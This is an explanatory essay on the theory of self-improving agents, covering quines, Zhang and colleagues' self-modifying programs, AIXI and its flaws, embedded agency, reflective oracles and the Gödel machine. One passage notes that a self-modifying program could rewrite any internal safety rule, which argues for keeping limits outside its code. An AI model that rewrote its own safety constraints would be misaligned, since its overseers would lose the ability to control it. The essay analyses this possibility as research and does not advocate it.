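The first half stores a template under the name c. In the template, %r marks a gap for quoted text, and %% will print as a single %. The second half uses c % c to put the template into its own gap, then prints the result. The output is "c = ", then the template in quotation marks, then "; print(c % c)", which together make up the whole program again.

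The template does the same job as von Neumann's description, since the program both copies it and follows it. Changes are also inherited in the same way. Python ignores anything after a # sign, so a programmer can add "# blue" without affecting how the program runs. Every later version will end with "# blue" if the programmer adds it at the end of the template, inside the quotation marks, but the next version will lose it if it was added at the end of the program, outside them.

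### A program that simulates and rewrites itself

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to define a program that tries to improve itself. They start with a procedure that takes the text of any program, simulates that program for at most T steps, scores the result and writes a revised text. The limit is needed because the simulation might otherwise never finish. The theorem then provides a program that applies this procedure to its own text. The revised version can do the same to itself, and so on. They call the capacity for self-simulation "introspection", but do not mean conscious experience.

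A program that can simulate and modify itself can provably reach any other program through a finite chain of self-modifications, with every version before the last keeping that ability. The program can change any part of its code, including the part that makes the changes. To replace that part safely, it stores the new code as inactive data, switches control to it, and only then overwrites the old code.

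The proof steps through all possible texts in order, with an evaluator that accepts every change. In practice, a program with a fixed evaluator and a fixed way of making changes would follow one path, which might lead nowhere useful. The theorem therefore shows how much such programs can change, but gives no reason to expect the changes to be improvements.

The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about safety. Because some chain of changes can rewrite any safety rule in the program's own code, they argue that a firm limit must be outside the code the program can change. That is a good reason not to rely on an internal rule alone, but it does not show that a particular system would ever remove one.

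They also prove that no evaluator can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. This follows from Turing's result that no program can tell in every case whether another program will stop. Suppose an evaluator could always tell whether a program meets some standard, and that a program which does nothing fails it. Given a program G that meets the standard, we could build a new one that runs some other program X, discards the result and then behaves like G. The new program would meet the standard only if X stops, so the evaluator would reveal whether X stops, contradicting Turing's result. An evaluator can still recognize many particular improvements. Zhang and colleagues avoid the general problem by scoring only the first T steps, but this misses any fault that appears later.

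Zhang and colleagues show that their program is equivalent to the Gödel machine if it uses a stricter evaluator, which accepts a change only with a proof that the change raises expected utility, and searches systematically for such proofs. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. "Equivalent" means that the two programs start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order and behave the same way in between. Schmidhuber's guarantee that each rewrite is optimal carries over, given his assumptions. That guarantee comes from the required proofs, and self-description alone would not provide it.

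### Why language models have only partial self-access

Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable knowledge of themselves. A model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which far outnumber the tokens it can read at once. The researchers find no established evidence that deployed models can inspect or control their own weights. Some AI agents can rewrite the code around a model, but this doesn't change the model itself.

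Another obstacle is that a transformer does a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so the network cannot run an open-ended simulation of itself in that pass. A model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning and reading it back, but then it is working on text, not on a representation of its own weights.

Experiments on models' self-knowledge have given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Binder and colleagues (2025), in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had trained on examples of it. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on grammar and found no such advantage. A model's statements about its own judgements matched them no better than one would expect from a similar model. A model that reports uncertainty may be repeating the way people write about uncertainty.

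It is less clear how much partial self-access would limit improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program needs an internal description of itself to make any edit it chooses to its own code, assuming it gets none of that code from outside. An agent that can open its own source code and weight files does not meet this assumption, so it may not need an internal description, though they regard such an agent as still dependent on outside support. A designer may not need a full description of itself anyway. Engineers build better computers without a map of their own brains, and a model might help design its successor in the same way.

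### The problem of measuring a threshold

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI has a threshold like von Neumann's critical size. They expect errors to build up and progress to stall below some level of self-modelling, but think each round of self-improvement could bring real gains beyond it. Their theorems do not prove this. The researchers have no scale for measuring how close a language model is to the threshold, and they leave open whether the change would be sudden or gradual.

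Von Neumann's threshold is just as hard to measure. In a 1970 passage that *von Neumann and Complexity* quotes, Burks pointed out that self-reproduction can be trivial. On a grid where a square switches on whenever one of its neighbours is on, a single lit square "reproduces" in every direction. Burks wanted to rule out such cases by requiring some minimum complexity, but he acknowledged several ways to define it. He chose to require that the machine also be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

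Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring von Neumann's threshold by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. But length is a poor measure of what a machine can do. A long string of random digits has no short description, and it does nothing. The length also depends on the available parts, as von Neumann recognized. He thought a machine made of simple parts might need millions of them, whereas the Python program above reproduces itself in 41 characters because the Python system already provides most of what it needs. He expected people to define complication properly only after studying some examples in detail, just as physicists had to study simple systems for a long time before arriving at the concepts of energy and entropy.

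## AIXI, a definition of ideal intelligence that mentions no brain

AIXI is an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives shorter explanations more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition fits in a single formula and contains nothing about neurons.

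Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess easy but would not produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in the wild. Those problems lack a precise statement, so he offers AIXI, which defines the task as collecting as much reward as possible in an unknown but computable world.

### Short programs and the universal prior

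A string of a million ones has a short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly does not. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length, and U is the reference machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. Most strings are complex in this sense. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand strings can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

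The choice of U changes K by at most a constant. If a 500-bit interpreter lets U run programs written for another machine, a string's complexity on U is at most 500 bits higher than on the other machine. K is also uncomputable, because a search for the shortest program has no general way to determine whether a candidate that is still running will ever stop.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to answer a question that Bayes' theorem leaves open, namely which prior probabilities to start from. Imagine that coin tosses supply the program for U. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

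ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), added over every program p whose output begins with x

Predicting from this prior is called Solomonoff induction. Given x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1) / ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. The method keeps every explanation that fits the data and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

Solomonoff induction learns any computable sequence quickly. Let pₜ be the probability it gives at step t to the symbol that actually comes next. Hutter's exposition shows that

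Σ (1 − pₜ)² ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K

where the sum covers every step, however many there are, and K is the complexity of the whole sequence. The proof uses the inequality (1 − p)² ≤ −½ ln p. Adding up the right-hand sides gives −½ ln of the prior probability of the whole sequence, and that probability is at least 2^(−K). If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the total is at most about 35. Every step on which the method gives the true symbol less than an even chance adds more than ¼, so there can be at most 138 such steps, even in an infinite sequence.

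If the world is partly random, the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge to the true probabilities, provided those are computable. Suppose a 100-bit program computes the true probabilities, and a forecaster who knew them would make 10,000 errors on average over some period. Solomonoff induction would make at most about 1,800 more on average.

### The action formula

Hutter's step was to put a version of this prior inside a decision rule. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In cycle k, AIXI chooses the action a_k that maximizes

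```
Σ_{o_k r_k}  max_{a_{k+1}}  Σ_{o_{k+1} r_{k+1}}  …  max_{a_m}  Σ_{o_m r_m}

   (r_k + … + r_m)  ×  Σ_{q fits}  2^(−ℓ(q))
```

- k is the current cycle and m is the last one the agent takes into account, known as its horizon.
- a, o and r are an action, an observation and a reward, and their subscripts give the cycle.
- q is a program for an environment. It reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. It "fits" if, when the reference machine U runs it on the actions from cycle 1 to cycle m, it prints exactly the observations and rewards of those cycles.
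- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.
- Σ adds over all the possibilities written beneath it, and max picks the action with the largest result.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce both the actual past and one possible future. AIXI multiplies this total by the reward that future would bring. It then works back from the last cycle to the present, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each point. Max and Σ alternate because the agent sees each observation before choosing its next action.

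### A choice between two levers

Suppose that an agent can pull a left or a right lever, and that only three programs could be running its world.

| Program | Length | Relative prior weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 bits | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 bits | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 12 bits | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The agent pulls the left lever and receives a reward of 5. Program A predicted a reward of 0, which rules it out. Programs B and C both predicted 5 with certainty, so the odds between them remain 4 to 1, giving B a probability of 80 percent and C 20 percent.

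If only one pull remains, AIXI pulls the left lever, because it gives a reward of 5 for certain, while the right lever has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.

If ten pulls remain, always pulling left earns 50. Pulling right once would reveal which program is running, because a payout of 10 rules out B and a payout of nothing rules out C. There is an 80 percent chance that the right lever pays nothing, in which case the agent goes back to the left lever and earns 45 from the other nine pulls. There is a 20 percent chance that it pays 10, in which case the agent keeps pulling right and earns 100. The expected total is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 100, or 56, so AIXI pulls right.

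AIXI therefore explores without a separate rule for curiosity. It seeks information only when it expects the information to bring more reward, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. The real AIXI would weigh infinitely many programs instead of three.

### What the proofs establish

By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the universal prior supplies the probabilities. Expected reward is an average, so another agent can still do better in a particular environment. If program B controls the levers, for example, an agent that never touches the right lever will do better than AIXI.

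Hutter also showed that AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions converge to the truth in any computable environment. He expected AIXI to be optimal in a stronger sense, but stated this as a claim, not a theorem. One obstacle is that some mistakes are permanent. In one computable world, pulling the left lever on the first cycle brings the maximum reward forever and pulling the right lever brings nothing forever, while in another the effects are reversed. An agent cannot know which world it is in before it acts, so no agent can do well in both.

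AIXI can also stop exploring too soon. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that it learns the value of what it does but not necessarily of what it never tries. They also show that Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not distinguish it from any other agent. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every agent meets this standard, even one that does nothing, because for any rival, some computable environment gives the agent a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 from the point where the two first act differently.

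### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

The average that AIXI maximizes can also serve as a score for other agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a formal definition that would cover human intelligence and other kinds too. Their measure gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum covers every computable environment ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Success in a 10-bit environment counts four times as much as equal success in a 12-bit one. AIXI has the highest possible score.

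The measure depends only on an agent's behaviour. In the version Leike and Hutter analyse, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so a long enough lookup table of AIXI's first actions can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Since the size of the table and the work of compiling it don't affect the score, the measure is a poor guide to whether a rewritten program has become more efficient.

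*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to weight simple environments more heavily. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) observe that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

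Genewein and colleagues use the measure informally to describe a scale that runs from human-level AI to AIXI. They warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model, which has already seen a great deal of data. Without that data, AIXI could easily lose to the model on a particular benchmark. A fair comparison would either give AIXI the same data or compare it with the model's architecture and training method together.

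### The cost of computing AIXI

Some uncomputable quantities are limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent needs at least this property if it is to guide practical research, and prove that AIXI lacks it. One reason is that AIXI must detect exact ties between the values of actions, and two values that agree to a billion decimal places may still differ at the next. They show that an agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem and is limit computable.

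Because AIXI is uncomputable, Hutter proposed AIXItl, which considers only policies that fit in l bits and take at most t steps per cycle. It accepts a policy only if there is a proof that the policy never overestimates its expected reward, and in each cycle it follows the accepted policy with the highest estimate. Its running time is on the order of t × 2^l. For policies of only 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹, far more than the atoms in the observable universe.

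Cruder approximations can run on a computer, and one that Joel Veness and colleagues built in 2011 learned tic-tac-toe and a simple version of Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues see a possible connection between AIXI and language models. A model that gives the next symbol a probability of 1/8 can encode that symbol in 3 bits, so training a model to predict text well also trains it to compress text. Short programs are the extreme form of compression. Adding search and planning to such a predictor would resemble AIXI's two-part design.

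Genewein and colleagues call these arguments incomplete and acknowledge that AIXI has not driven modern AI. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield an engine design. A computable substitute will also have blind spots, because Shane Legg proved a limit on how much a simple predictor can learn to predict.

### How a bad reference machine ruins AIXI

Changing the reference machine adds only a fixed number of errors to Solomonoff induction, because new data keep arriving whatever it predicts. But an agent's data depend on its actions, so a bad prior can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct the prior.

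Leike and Hutter prove this with a "dogmatic prior". They pick any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture. As long as the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so the odds stay at 10 to 1. Deviating would therefore bring zero reward with probability 10/11 and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent will keep doing nothing whenever it expects that to bring more than 0.1.

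An AIXI with such a prior can score close to the lowest possible value on the Legg–Hutter measure. If the prior favours a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI will do worse than random guessing. A biased choice of the measure's own reference machine can instead give the policy "do nothing" close to the highest possible score. The indifference prior makes all actions equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from acting.

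A sensible designer would not choose these contrived machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine. Requiring it to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine must then be chosen. Forcing the agent to explore would remove the dependence on the prior, but the agent would have to take actions that it expects to be disastrous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of reference machine.

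### An agent outside its world

Even with a good prior, AIXI does not describe a machine that could improve itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is running their brain. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, an embedded agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same kind of parts, and the world can alter her parts.

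AIXI resembles Alexei because of how its action formula treats future actions. Every program q takes those actions as inputs, and the formula assumes that AIXI will choose all of them, up to cycle m, by the same maximization. Suppose AIXI controls a robot arm next to its own computer. It can consider a world in which hitting the computer lowers its reward, or a program that ignores its later actions, as if the game controller had come unplugged. But it can't represent the blow as a change to the rule by which it chooses, or represent a better version of that rule.

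Death is a partial exception, because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If 0 has a probability of 0.5 and 1 has a probability of 0.3, the missing 0.2 belongs to programs that print nothing more. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions and works out the consequences of treating the missing probability as a chance of death. This lets the agent consider that its experience might end, but not that its mind might be altered and carry on.

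AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable worlds, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. If two AIXIs played against each other, neither would have the correct explanation of the other's moves among its hypotheses, as Bayesian guarantees usually require.

The simplest repair is to treat actions and percepts (observations together with rewards) as one sequence and predict it with Solomonoff's prior. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and prove that it can fail even in a world where each percept just copies the preceding action. If an adversary picks a suitable uncomputable sequence of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to 1 prevents this failure in worlds without randomness.

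### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

A more successful repair changes what the hypotheses can compute. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano defined a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. Each question has the form "Does program M output 1 with a probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

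Letting the oracle answer randomly when the probability is exactly ½ removes the usual contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong, because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed.

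When the agent and its environments can all consult the same oracle, a version of AIXI can belong to its own class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call this reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. One reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate the agent ever more closely, which is not possible for exact AIXI.

The oracle also resolves an old problem in game theory. Bayesian players learn to predict one another if each gives some probability to the strategies the others use, a condition called a "grain of truth". But each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about it. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. For years researchers mostly proved that particular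 approaches could not work.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) construct such a class. It contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class itself. They prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Players who don't know the rules of the game can also approach such an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act as if it were true for a while, and then pick again.

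In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If either player could predict the other's coin for certain, the other would have a reason to switch. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, which the oracle's random answers make possible. All these strategies are limit computable, but the theorem gives no practical bound on how long an approximation would take.

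### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans by searching through every possible sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces most of that search with a prediction of its own behaviour. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It estimates the reward from taking each available action now and then behaving as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This makes its behaviour slightly better than predicted, and its predictions later adjust to match.

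Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, agree with an earlier criticism that the original proof of Self-AIXI's optimality rested on unjustified assumptions. They repair the proof by making the agent occasionally act at random. They also present a new agent, AIQI, that has no model of the world. It directly predicts the total future reward that would follow each action, giving less weight to later rewards, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction.

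AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within ε of the best possible if its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards, which reflective oracles can ensure. If ε is 0.1 and each cycle of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10 percent, Kim and Lee's proof covers an agent that acts at random in at most one cycle in a thousand, but the agent must keep taking occasional random actions forever. The guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent whose past actions have put high rewards out of reach could still satisfy it. The result shows that an ideal agent does not need an explicit model of the world, although every earlier agent of this kind had one.

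*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further in removing the boundary between agent and world. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that produce its actions along with everything else, and simpler universes have higher prior probability. As in joint AIXI, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about the world, but reflective oracles ensure that its hypotheses include a universe containing the agent itself. Genewein and colleagues credit this work with addressing AIXI's inability to consider itself or other agents like it.

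Treating actions as evidence changes some decisions. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that regards the other's choice as independent of its own should defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other does. An embedded agent might believe that the other will make the same choice with probability s, perhaps because both run similar code. Its expected reward is then 3s for cooperating and s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s, for defecting. Cooperation is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

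Meulemans and colleagues show that a simplicity prior encourages such beliefs, because a universe in which two agents share code has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Decision theorists have long disputed whether the resulting choice is rational. Causal decision theorists argue that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so the correlation between them is not a reason to cooperate.

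An agent that predicts its own actions faces another difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and the expected reward given that action is 0 divided by 0. Worse, an agent that reasons by proof can prove that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, which is true only because the agent goes on to take the $5. Random exploration keeps every action's probability above zero, which avoids the division by zero but not the problem with proofs.

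### Planning against the worst case

Reflective oracles deal with the missing hypothesis by adding it to the agent's class. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed since 2020, lets an agent manage without a complete description of its world. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of environments, and the agent picks the policy that does best in the worst member of the set:

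choose π to maximize min V(π, ν), where ν ranges over the set

Suppose an agent knows the left lever always gives a reward of at least 4. The right lever gives anything from 0 to 10, through a process too complicated for the agent to model. The worst case is 4 for the left lever and 0 for the right, so the agent pulls left. It doesn't have to assign a probability to each way the right lever might work.

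A hypothesis can therefore describe part of a world and leave the rest open. In the world where joint AIXI failed, "each percept copies the preceding action" is a complete hypothesis of this kind, and it remains true whatever produces the actions. If the real environment belongs to the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value. However, planning for the worst case makes the agent cautious, and a set broad enough to be sure of including the real environment may also include environments so bad that the guaranteed reward is very low.

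Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends the theory to agents inside a physical world. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as a more extreme departure from AIXI than the repairs they study.

### Why AIXI has nothing to improve

AIXI learns about its environment, but the rule by which it learns and chooses actions never changes. In Good's terms, it lacks learning of type II, in which a system improves its own method of modification. Such learning would not help AIXI, because with unlimited computation it already finds the best action given its beliefs. Real machines would rewrite themselves largely because their time and memory are limited.

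Most of the repaired agents share this gap. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI's reliance on unlimited computation a serious limitation, and leave open how that agent would treat recursive self-improvement. A 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring does allow for self-improvement, because the agent is a pattern of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Any process in that universe, including the agent, can overwrite those bits. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

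According to Demski and Garrabrant, a theory for Emmy would also have to explain how she can improve herself with some assurance that the changes will help and will leave her goals intact. If the new version is more intelligent, she won't be able to predict each of its decisions, so she will need a way to justify trusting it without those predictions. Researchers call this Vingean reflection.

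## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself after a proof

Unlike AIXI, the Gödel machine is meant for computers with limited resources, which can benefit from rewriting themselves. It rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. A rewrite can change any part of the code, including the part that decides on rewrites. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named the machine after Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a formal system can express statements about its own proofs.

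The programmer specifies the machine's goal as a utility function, and one version of the machine is better than another if it has higher expected utility. The design therefore does not depend on any account of which abilities make up intelligence.

### The solver, the searcher and the axioms

The machine runs two programs side by side. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any problem-solving program, even a poor one. The searcher looks for useful rewrites by producing candidate programs and proofs about them. A scheduler divides the computer's time between the two. All three are ordinary code in the machine's memory, so a rewrite can change any of them. AIXItl also relies on proofs, but its proof searcher can never change.

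The searcher reasons from six kinds of axiom, all supplied by the designer:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory.
- Reward axioms fix the cost of instructions and the value of inputs. For example, the total reward might rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to the machine. They might allow any computable probability distribution, or they might predict every response exactly.
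- Uncertainty axioms are the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of the machine's memory at the start, including its own program.
- Utility axioms define the overall goal.

The machine can contain a full description of its own program without an infinite regress, just as a program can print its own text.

In the standard version, utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

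u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + … + r(T) ], given s and Env

Here s is the complete state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. E_μ is the average under a probability distribution μ that the environment axioms allow. The solver can't use the time it spends on proofs to earn rewards, so this total accounts for the effort of thinking, as Good had said a theory of rational behaviour should.

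The searcher can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule to earlier lines, or recording an observation. An observation might be that bits 6 to 9 of memory were 1001 at step 7,775,555. Observations let the machine reason from sensor data or from the output of a program it has just run.

The searcher looks for proofs by running short programs called proof techniques, which print proofs. Each technique has a probability, which is smaller for longer techniques, and gets time in proportion to its probability. The search runs in phases, each twice as long as the one before. Suppose a technique with a probability of 1/1,024 needs 1,000 steps to print a useful proof. It first gets that many steps in phase 20. By the end of that phase, the whole search has used at most about two million steps.

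The search takes roughly 1/P(w) times as long as the best technique. Schmidhuber calls the method asymptotically optimal because this factor does not depend on the size of the problem. The factor can still make the search impractical, since it is about 10³⁰ for a technique that takes 100 bits to write. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find rewrites that reduce such delays.

### The target theorem

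Before the machine can change itself, the searcher must prove a statement of the following form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

```
u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁) ]

   >  u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁) ]
```

- t₁ is the step at which the change would happen.
- s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the machine and its environment at that step. The machine's state includes switchprog, the candidate program that would carry out the rewrite.
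- switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, switchprog takes control of the machine at t₁. If it is 0, the machine carries on as before.
- ⊕ means "with this one change", so the two sides describe states that differ only in the switchbit.
- u is the utility function defined above.

In words, running switchprog at t₁ has a higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. The theorem refers to a particular step because proofs take time, and a change worth making now may not be worth making an hour later.

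### One rewrite, step by step

Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 seconds and gets a reward of 1 each time it presses a lever, which takes one second. It alternates between one second of pressing the lever and one second of searching for proofs, so it will earn 500 if it never rewrites itself.

1. At second 350, the searcher writes a candidate into switchprog. The candidate would delete the searcher and press the lever every second. Installing it would take 10 seconds.
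2. The searcher sets t₁ at second 400 and works out the value of switching. After the installation, 590 seconds would remain, so switching is worth 590.
3. The searcher then needs an upper limit on the value of not switching. It can't use 300, which is what the present routine would earn in the remaining 600 seconds, because the unchanged machine would keep searching and might find something better. Suppose the axioms imply that finding and proving another candidate would take at least 40 seconds. The machine would earn 20 in that time. Even if a perfect rewrite then took effect instantly, it could earn only 560 more, so waiting is worth at most 580.
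4. At second 395, the searcher completes the proof. A checking routine confirms that second 400 has not yet passed, sets the switchbit to 1, waits for the right moment and hands control to switchprog.

The proof shows only that waiting is worth less than 590. If the installation took 30 seconds, switching would be worth 570 and this proof would fail. The searcher would then need a tighter limit on the value of waiting, or a different candidate.

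### Why a proved switch beats waiting

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved a target theorem, switching now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem addresses the worry that a machine that accepts the first improvement it finds may miss a better one.

The proof depends on what "not switching" means. A machine that doesn't switch keeps running its present program, which includes the searcher. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already covers every rewrite the searcher might find and adopt later. If one of them made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and a reliable proof system would not prove it. This is why the candidate in the lever example had to beat 580, not 300.

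"Global" has a limited meaning here. The machine has found a program that is better than continuing its present search, but not the best possible one. A rewrite that took one second to install would have earned 599 from second 400, but the machine had not found such a rewrite, and looking for one would have taken too long.

The target theorem also covers changes to the searcher. A new searcher affects which rewrites the machine will make later, and utility includes the effects of those rewrites because it counts rewards up to the end of the machine's life. The machine therefore doesn't need a second program to improve its method of improvement, or a third to improve the second. Schmidhuber describes all these levels as collapsed into one.

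Suppose a rewrite would double the searcher's speed and take 10 seconds to install. If the next useful discovery was 2,000 seconds of searching away, the machine would reach it after 1,010 seconds. Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove that a speed-up like this is worth the short installation time for a machine with a long life. The proof would still need some reason to expect a discovery, since the machine would waste the 10 seconds if it found nothing. In the lever world, by contrast, deleting the searcher makes sense because there is so little left to learn.

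The same rule applies to the machine's goal. It can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better by the present function, so it can't adopt a new one simply because the new one would assign huge rewards. Later versions may not contain the original goal. After its rewrite, the lever machine has no searcher, so it no longer uses a utility function. The proof still guarantees that its behaviour will have good results by the original standard, provided that the axioms are right.

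### What the guarantee depends on

Consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose the lever jams permanently after 60 presses in a row, and the designer did not know this. The searcher's proof would be valid, but the rewritten machine would earn 60 instead of 590, while the original would have earned at least 300 if it had left its routine alone. The rewritten machine could not correct the mistake, because it would have deleted its searcher.

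Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by including it in the axioms and proving statements about expected rewards, as researchers already do when they analyse learning algorithms. If the designer allowed a 10 percent chance that the lever would jam, the expected value of switching would fall to 0.9 × 590 + 0.1 × 60 = 537. That is below the limit of 580 for waiting, so the earlier proof would no longer justify switching. This approach works only if the designer has thought of jams or has chosen assumptions broad enough to include them. Broader assumptions are more likely to be true, but less follows from them, and useful proofs are harder to find.

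Some improvements will have no proof, because any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Others will have proofs too long to find in the time available. Small changes are often easier to prove useful than complete redesigns. Schmidhuber gives the example of a hungry agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now.

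Schmidhuber argues that these limits should not worry us, because if a rewrite can't be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". He underrates what people achieve by testing. Engineers adopted the transformer without a proof that it would work better than earlier networks. Schmidhuber's own earlier "success-story algorithm" measured whether rewards had come faster since each self-modification, and undid the changes that had not helped. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the older method could use evidence when no proof was available.

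*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) identifies a difficulty in comparing a switch with carrying on. The machine can't prove that its own formal system is consistent, so it can't prove that its searcher won't later use a contradiction to justify an arbitrary rewrite, which might happen to be excellent. It therefore can't prove that a particular switch is strictly better than carrying on. The lever machine avoids this problem because its limit of 580 holds for anything the searcher might accept, whether or not the proof is sound. Few realistic worlds would provide such a limit. Löb's theorem raises a related problem when the new version will keep making rewrites based on its own proofs.

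None of this contradicts the optimality theorem, which applies only to switches that the machine has proved worthwhile. The theorem also holds for a machine that never finds such a proof. That machine runs its original solver for its whole lifetime, with less computing time than the solver would have had alone.

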